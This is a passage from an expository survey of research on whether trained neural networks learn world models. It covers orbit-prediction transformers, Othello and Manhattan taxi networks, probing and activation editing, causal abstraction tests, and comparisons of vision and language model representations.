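4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same held-out inputs.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state get matching predictions, and whether inputs in different states get different ones.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because a small dataset leaves many extrapolations open. For outputs of 0 or 1, it gives two scores, averaged over all copies:

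respecting state = share of same-state pairs with equal predictions

distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs with equal predictions

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line and can move left, move right or stay. The move sequences "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, and "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both lead to position 3. The table gives predictions for these four inputs, in that order, from four fine-tuned copies of three imaginary networks.

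| The network groups inputs by | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 0000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

The network that groups by position is ideal, but it scores only 0.5 for distinguishing, because two positions with random outputs have the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale the rows become 1 and 1, 0 and 0.5, and 1 and 0. The probe needs both scores because a network that gives every input the same answer, as in the last row, scores 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing.

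Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which the output was a random linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Inputs that get similar outputs from the oracle should also get similar outputs from the transformer, but the transformer often made different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state. It also made similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

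### Five laws of gravity

A second experiment tested whether the transformer could predict the force on a planet. The researchers fine-tuned it on orbits from our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². From five samples of the transformer's predictions, the program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leave out distance. When the predictions came from the oracle, the program found Newton's law all five times.

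The experiments mostly rule out missing information about mass as the reason for the network's wrong force law. Heavy and light planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, so their positions contain almost no information about their own masses, and no learner could infer from them a force proportional to mass. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1, so the mass dropped out. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance but has the wrong shape and omits one of the masses.

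The five formulas are good evidence that the network did not apply one compact law to the new task, but weaker evidence that it contains five laws. They all describe the same fine-tuned network, sampled at different points. If its predictions followed no simple formula, a search limited to short formulas would probably return a different poor fit for each sample. The formulas therefore don't show what the network used instead of a single law.

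### Lattices, Othello and legal moves

The researchers also ran the probe on two simpler worlds. One is a lattice, a line of two to five positions like the one in the example. The other is Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. The researchers tested five architectures, including transformers, recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and Mamba-2, a newer relative of recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and update a fixed-size memory. After the networks were pretrained on move sequences, each one's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time.

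The table compares pretrained networks with untrained ones, which see only the small datasets. The lattice scores are for five positions.

| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
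| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining made every architecture better at respecting state, though the transformer scored lowest afterward. On Othello, pretraining made all five architectures worse at distinguishing boards and did not improve the transformer's ability to respect them.

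Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. On a line of five positions, the middle three all allow the same three moves. Each move in the training sequences was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the ideal prediction is the same at all three positions, and a network can make that prediction even if it represents them alike. A recurrent network still has to keep track of its position for later predictions, because its memory is its only record of the earlier moves, whereas a transformer can access those moves directly. That may be why the recurrent networks did better here.

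In both worlds, all five architectures confused two states more often when the states had the same legal moves, as expected if the suspicion is right. On Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board, the Mamba models often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

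The networks had still learned something about the board. When trained on far more data to decide which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and one that started untrained reached 75.4%. The probe's scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the copies receive. With 10 examples per dataset, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting Othello boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The scores therefore depend on both the network and how it was fine-tuned, and small differences between them mean little.

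### Language models and the unnamed force

Newton's law appears many times in the training data of language models, so Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force task to three of them: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the outcomes as forces.

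The puzzle in the paper's printed prompt is easy for anyone who suspects an inverse-square law. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so their product is 0.0212. The product at another labelled position is also 0.0212, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives every missing outcome.

Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not find the right law in any model's answers. The formulas it did find were simpler than those from the orbit transformer. These models could presumably all recite the inverse-square law, so the failure was in recognising where it applies. The experiment was small and used models from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

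### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

Liu and colleagues traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to the bins. Each bin starts with its own random vector, so bin 3,500 is initially no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 10, and the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. Plotted with that readout, a circular orbit appears as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out gravity. The network still predicted positions almost perfectly, so it may have stored finer information in a non-linear form, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible in principle.

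They measured how such maps form by training small transformers on simple oscillations in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens,

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving the bin vectors more than about eight entries hardly helped.

Vafa and colleagues had tried feeding in the coordinates as numbers instead of bins, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when such a network uses its own predictions as input, small errors build up until the planet crashes into the sun or flies off. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training while still scoring the network on the true next position, which taught it to correct errors. With the best noise level, networks that used continuous coordinates did better than those that used bins at every amount of data tested.

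Even then, what the network learned depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could take as input. Liu and colleagues trained probes to read two sets of quantities from its activations. One set describes the ellipse and consists of the lengths of its axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The other describes the gravitational force.

| Context length | Ellipse parameters, R² | Force, R² |
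|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long context, the network fit a curve through past positions, as Kepler did. With a context of two, it instead worked from one moment to the next, like Newton. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

The networks with long contexts also made better long-range forecasts. Fitting a curve through many points averages out their errors, whereas a step-by-step calculation passes each error on to the next step. A researcher who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. This directly supports the sceptics' premise that training for prediction does not favour mechanisms.

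### Whether a decodable force is a causal model

The result for two positions is less impressive than 0.999 suggests. Newton's step-by-step rule can be rearranged as

a(r(t)) ≈ [ r(t + Δ) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δ) ] / Δ²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two input positions and the next position. If a network predicts well and keeps its inputs and prediction in its activations, a linear probe can recover the components of the acceleration, however the network made the prediction. The strength of the force is not such a weighted sum, so recovering it accurately with a linear probe is better evidence that the network calculates something like gravity.

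A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes of Othello networks with a "floor", the share of the board that one can predict without working out which discs flip. For the planets, the floor would be how well a probe can read the force from a network that does not use it. The ellipse-fitting network may not use the force, and its score of about 0.9 suggests that the floor is high. Liu and colleagues probed the activations but did not edit them, so we also don't know whether the two-position network's predictions depend on the force signal.

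If they do, the network would have a rule that still holds after some interventions. If something knocks the planet off course, the network should make one bad prediction and then recover, because both positions in its context will then be on the new path. An ellipse-fitting network would still have dozens of positions from the old orbit in its context.

But if the sun suddenly lost half its mass while the planet was on a circular orbit, the planet would be moving exactly fast enough to escape and would never come back. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues the sun always has the same mass, so training did not require the network to represent mass as a variable, and two positions do not reveal it. The network would keep applying a force twice as strong as the real one and, if run on its own predictions, would keep the planet on its circular orbit. In the terms of a structural causal model,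 the network might have the mechanism that links position to acceleration, but it has no variable for the sun's mass and cannot predict the effect of do(mass = half). These two cases follow from how the networks work and are not reported experiments.

### What the experimenters supplied

The two studies of orbits measured different things, so the second is not simply a correction of the first. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network applies Newton's law to a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe can find force in the activations. The second study shows that the poor map resulted from training choices rather than a fixed limit of transformers, since its own networks are also transformers, but it does not establish that those networks would pass the inductive bias probe.

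Liu and colleagues describe their three changes as minimal assumptions. Two of them, continuous coordinates and noisy contexts, are general. The third is more specific, since it limits the context to two positions, exactly the number that Newton's step-by-step rule needs. Someone studying an unknown phenomenon could try every context length, but would need a reason other than forecasting accuracy to prefer the short one. They would also need to know which quantity to probe for, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

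Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, built much more physics into their model and also recovered more from it. They used 30 years of real positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculates equal and opposite interactions between each pair of bodies, adds up the interactions on each body, and divides the total by an adjustable number that acts as that body's mass. This builds in Newton's second and third laws. They also rotated the data at random, so that no direction in space was special, and represented distances on a logarithmic scale. Training only had to find the force law and the masses.

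Symbolic regression on the pairwise part of the network found the correct formula, in which force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The first mass estimates were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced that part of the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as small moons, which barely affect the others, so their masses are nearly unidentifiable.

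The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network from which the program had extracted it. Lemos and colleagues say the formula should hold at any scale, even for galaxies, while the network is accurate only for inputs like its training data. So even with most of mechanics built in, the network had learned the force only for such inputs, and the general law came from a separate search for simple formulas. They say the discovery was possible only because of the prior knowledge they had supplied. Human physicists also depend on prior knowledge to some extent, since Newton worked with concepts and data he had inherited.

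### The street map inside a taxi network

The same question applies to places as well as forces. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that give the origin, the destination and every turn. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third on random walks.

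All three networks almost always chose a legal turn, but this is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time. The "compression" test therefore uses longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner with the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test 10% of the time, and the one trained on random walks passed 50%.

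Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours by replacing some of each network's chosen turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid rides from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. The random-walk network still produced valid rides 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

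In the same study, GPT-4, which is now an old model, solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people. But for about four in five pairs of clue lists with the same meaning, it accepted some further clue after one list and rejected that clue after the other.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. The network had also learned the streets. When they set its internal position to one intersection and supplied a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

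*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may wrongly suggest that a network's world model is sound. Beckmann and colleagues have better evidence than probes because they edited the activations. Just before the last turn of a ride, they replaced the network's representation of its current corner with that of another corner next to the destination. The network then output the correct turn for the new corner in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the representation of a random corner and 0% without an edit.

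According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network's routes implied such a strange map because the network sometimes represents the wrong corner as its current location. The patterns for thousands of corners share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true corner weakens, and the signal for a wrong corner can become stronger. Such rides were very rare in training. In the compression test, the activations indicated the correct corner after both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct corner raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

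This is strong evidence that a network can contain an accurate map and still behave as if it had a bad one. But the repair was only partial, and the researchers had to give the network its location. The evidence also does not extend to the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on altered street lengths.

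They also found that corners with the same legal turns have similar patterns, the same grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues had found on the lattice and in Othello. In a smaller network they followed through training, these groups appeared before the individual corners became distinct and largely remained afterwards. When the network represents the wrong position, the grouping reduces the resulting errors, because a turn that is legal at the wrong corner is usually legal at the right one. A network that groups states by their legal moves may therefore also have a full map.

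The choice of training data seems to have mattered most. Random walks leave a corner by any of its streets, while shortest routes use far fewer combinations of streets. The amount of data also differed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered street lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better on compression.

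Othello shows the same pattern. In the 2024 study, a transformer trained on championship games failed the compression test almost every time. One trained on synthetic games passed it 98% of the time, so it almost always treated different openings that lead to the same board as equivalent when it continued a game. Yet the pretrained Othello transformer of 2025 scored only 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike when it learned a new task about the board. A network may use the state of the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it when it learns a new one.

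## What is found inside trained networks

A researcher who looks inside a network for some quantity, such as air pressure or a taxi's position, can make three claims about it, each stronger than the last. The quantity is decodable if a probe can read it off the activations. The network uses the quantity if editing it changes the output. The quantity stands for a cause in the world if the edit changes the output in the same way that changing the real quantity would change the real outcome.

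A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might store them in separate units and add all three in its last layer. A linear probe could then read off x + y perfectly by adding two of the units, although the network never computes that sum. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

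A network can also use a quantity that causes nothing, as the storm forecaster does if its forecast depends on the barometer.

### Editing the Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind predates the Othello tests described so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move is one of 60 words, such as C5 or D6, naming the squares that start empty. The network received no board, no rules and no hint that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

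After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained on about 112,000 games from human championships, made an illegal prediction 5.2% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

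They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. If these more flexible probes were working out the board by themselves from traces of the moves, they should also have succeeded on the untrained network.

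To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as the other colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the network partly restored the old colour from unedited activations. They then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

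In these data the board is a cause, because the discs determine which moves are legal and the program that generated the games chose among the legal moves. Editing the network's record of a disc changed its predictions almost exactly as changing a real disc would change the legal moves. The unreachable boards strengthen the result, since the network could not have memorised the right moves for boards that never occurred in training. By the standard set out above, the network represents causes within the game, which no one has shown for the circle of months.

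Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

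colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up activations, so it can read m but cannot multiply it by t. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

This made the edits much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a single fixed direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc the same way cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. It reports that the models learned similar features of the board, which a method without labels matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy.

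The network's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the represented board still worked at that stage, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably has more than one way of finding a legal move. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an experiment in which only the deeper Othello networks used their representation of the board.

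### Many partial rules

A person given a list of Othello moves would replay the game, flipping discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, up to 60 in all. Theirs has eight, so it must work out the board some other way.

A network trained on Othello games may use a large collection of partial rules. One rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is often right, because the new disc may have trapped B4 and C4 against D4. It can be wrong if the new disc trapped discs along a diagonal instead. With enough such rules, some can correct the errors of others.

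*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a "bag of heuristics" in language models doing arithmetic, and cites similar findings about the Othello network. The researchers studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single word, so the digits are not separate in its input. The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

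The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron favoured answers ending in 8, and a third favoured answers from 130 to 165, only 158 would get support from all three. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems they applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The remaining types still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

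A method can add up partial scores and still apply a general rule. The network that learned modular addition adds up scores from five circles, none of which determines the answer alone, but it applies the same trigonometric identity to every pair of numbers. In the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does not help find 358. Their results are therefore good evidence of local rules in these models. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for models that read one digit at a time. The results also may not apply to models that write out their working.

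The partial rules are compatible with the network representing the Othello board. The network could use the rules to compute the board, and the edits show that its moves depend on the result. But the rules undermine the inference that a network with an accurate representation of the board must also have a compact version of the rules of Othello. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to the next row, so the network would have to learn a separate one there.

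### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the model, and intervenes on both the model and the network. In the version Geiger and colleagues introduced, the researcher intervenes on the network by running it on one input, saving the activations at some location, and pasting them in while the network processes another input.

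Take an algorithm that adds three numbers by first computing S = x + y and then S + z. The hypothesis is that location L in the network corresponds to S. The researcher runs the network on (7, 5, 4) and saves the activations at L. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 7 + 5 + 3 = 15. Other hypotheses predict other numbers:

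| Information at L that affects the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 15 |
| y + z | 10 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x alone | 12 |
| x + y + z | 16 |
| none | 6 |

In general, if a is the input the network is processing and a′ is the source of the swapped activations, the algorithm C fits the network N when

C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

for every pair of inputs. A single pair can mislead. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But if L carried y + z, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12.

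Even with a perfect match, L might hold x and y separately instead of their sum, because swapping both has the same effect as swapping the sum. The researcher can check by trying to swap x alone. If swapping some part of L changes x from 1 to 7 and leaves y at 2, the network has not yet added them.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Particular neurons rarely correspond to particular variables, so they used a generalised swap, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. This swap rotates the activations into new coordinates, exchanges some of those coordinates, and rotates back. They trained the rotation to make the swaps match the algorithm as closely as possible.

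Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11 they could swap only the complete sum. Between those layers, no informative hypothesis fitted all the inputs. The hypothesis that the network adds x and y first fitted better than the hypotheses that it starts with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z while processing y. The researchers therefore let the hypothesis vary with the input. This describes the network more accurately, but requiring greater accuracy leaves more inputs unexplained.

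### Data from a known causal model

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on examples labelled by a program whose causal structure they knew. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "No angry baker eats no bread", for example, contradicts "every baker eats no bread". The program works out how the corresponding words are related, then combines these relations phrase by phrase until it has the relation between the two sentences. Each phrase has its own variable, computed from the variables for its parts.

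The language model BERT, fine-tuned on these data, labeled 88.5% of new examples correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM trained from scratch. Geiger and colleagues then made swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples. For each swap, the program can compute the exact counterfactual label, meaning the label the example would have had if the nouns had been related differently and everything else had stayed the same. For nearly every phrase they tested, BERT's answers matched the program's throughout a substantial subset of the examples, while the subsets for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location in BERT, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer.

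BERT had partly reproduced the causal structure of the program that labelled its data. However, its training also included the correct relation for every pair of corresponding phrases, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would discover the intermediate variables from sentence labels alone. The variables are also relations between phrases, so even a complete match would not show that BERT encodes causal relations between the things the phrases describe, such as bakers and bread.

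### When a match means little

Rotations can only rearrange activations in simple ways. If the researcher allows any map between activations and variables, passing the test is no longer evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, such maps can match any network to any algorithm.

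This can happen with a lookup table. Suppose a network has memorised the sum of every three numbers and never adds anything. Its activations still identify the input. An unrestricted map could decode (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) from them, calculate that the swap should give 12, and write in the activations that belong to (4, 5, 3). The network would then output 12, as the addition algorithm predicts, even though the map did the addition.

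Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. The usual assumption is that the encoding is linear. Under that assumption the Othello result is well supported, because adding one fixed direction to the activations can't compute which moves are legal, so the network must do so. But a linear map is not always the natural choice. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two bodies. Whether it encodes distance linearly depends on whether one treats distance or its square as the basic quantity.

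Edits can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. A swap that takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also found that three common methods of editing language models produce unnatural activations.

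Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations h by weights W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. Others can activate pathways that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which such a pathway produced exactly the output the researcher's hypothesis predicted. They propose, as an initial step, adding a penalty when fitting the map to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the departures without making the swaps less accurate.

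This objection could apply to the Othello edits, especially those that create unreachable boards, whose activations can never arise in a legal game. Still, the network's predictions matched the legal moves on nearly all of 1,000 such boards. An unused pathway would be very unlikely to produce so many specific sets of moves by accident.

### Steering along curves

If natural activations lie on a curve, an edit can avoid unnatural states by following that curve. This may be why Wurgaft and colleagues found that edits along curved paths moved the network's answer through the weekdays in order, while edits along straight paths made it jump. On some straight paths, words unrelated to the task became more probable than any expected answer. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, specifying an orderly sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The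 activations they found traced the same curve. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the shape of the representation affects what the network does.

Their curve is a non-linear map, so Sutter and colleagues' objection applies to it in principle. But it is a smooth curve fitted through only seven points, the average activations for each answer, so it has little capacity to perform a calculation itself.

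Wurgaft and colleagues did not establish whether the curve represents causes. They grouped the activations by the correct answer and edited them at layer 28 of 32, so they were probably changing the answer itself shortly before the network gave it. The edits don't show how the network got from "four days after Monday" to Friday.

The video network with the car in a valley is a better case because the car's position in the simulation influences what happens next. One could test for a causal model by making an edit that moves the car to a steeper part of the hill, then checking whether it speeds up as gravity requires.

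## Whether one representation serves many domains

A network could accurately represent an Othello board, a car's position and the days of the week with no connection between the three representations. Critics who say that models hold separate local maps mean something like this. Researchers have looked for connections by comparing networks trained on different kinds of data and by testing whether a single network uses the same piece of knowledge for several purposes.

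### Comparing neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare pictures and sentences to these shadows, and propose that large enough networks recover the same world from either.

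The activations of a vision model and a language model have no coordinates in common, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take pictures with captions. For each one they find the k nearest pictures by the vision model's distances and the k nearest captions by the language model's distances, and work out what share of the two lists matches. The score is the average share. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

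| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, frying pan | 0.5 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, lime | lime, frying pan | 0.5 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, lime | racket, lime | 0.5 |
| Racket | frying pan, tennis ball | tennis ball, lime | 0.5 |
| Frying pan | racket, tennis ball | lemon, lime | 0 |

The vision model groups things by shape and the language model groups them by use. Their agreement score is 0.4, but lists drawn at random would score 0.5 on average, because each list holds two of only four candidates. The score is therefore not evidence of partial agreement.

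Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the share of ten nearest neighbours they had in common. Chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

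### A shared table of co-occurrence

They also offer a theory of what the networks converge on, which assumes an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For two observations a and b, the best representation f is one where f(a) · f(b) equals M(a, b) up to a constant, where M is the table of excess co-occurrence that word embeddings also approximate. Because pictures and descriptions match events one to one, two pictures co-occur as often as the two matching descriptions, so a network trained on either arrives at the same table.

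Huh and colleagues checked this on real data using colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours, placing those that often appeared together close to each other. This arrangement resembled the layouts of colours both in human perception and in language models trained only on text.

So the theory predicts convergence on statistical proximity, and even a perfect score would not show causal content. In the earlier barometer example, a low reading and a storm occur together on 13.4% of days, a low reading on 26% and a storm on 22%, so the entry for the pair is log [0.134 / (0.26 × 0.22)], or about 0.85. A network trained on photographs and one trained on weather reports would both arrive at 0.85. Networks in a world where barometers caused storms would also arrive at 0.85 if the frequencies were the same,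 because M(a, b) equals M(b, a). In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, agreement between networks is evidence of statistical but not structural identifiability.

### Agreement on categories, not on details

In the five-item example, both models put the lime near the tennis ball. The vision model does so because they look alike, and the language model because no other item is a closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that many matches among 1,024 pictures arise this way. When they increased the number of candidates, up to 15 million captioned pictures, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car.

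Pairs of models of the same kind kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same treatment, so the collapse isn't just due to the larger collection. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues show are mostly near-duplicate photographs that their cleaning missed. When they increased k with the collection so that the neighbours always made up 1% of it, the score held steady. Vision and language models therefore seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

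Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also compared models by correlating their distances between all pairs of items. The correlation between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between two vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) disputed the measurements themselves. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling the pairing of items. Most of the convergence in measures of overall layout disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. Width may not be the main cause, however. In a preregistered test on one family of language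 models, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reduced every model to 128 dimensions, and the trend in one measure of overall layout hardly changed (from 0.92 to 0.85 at the last layer).

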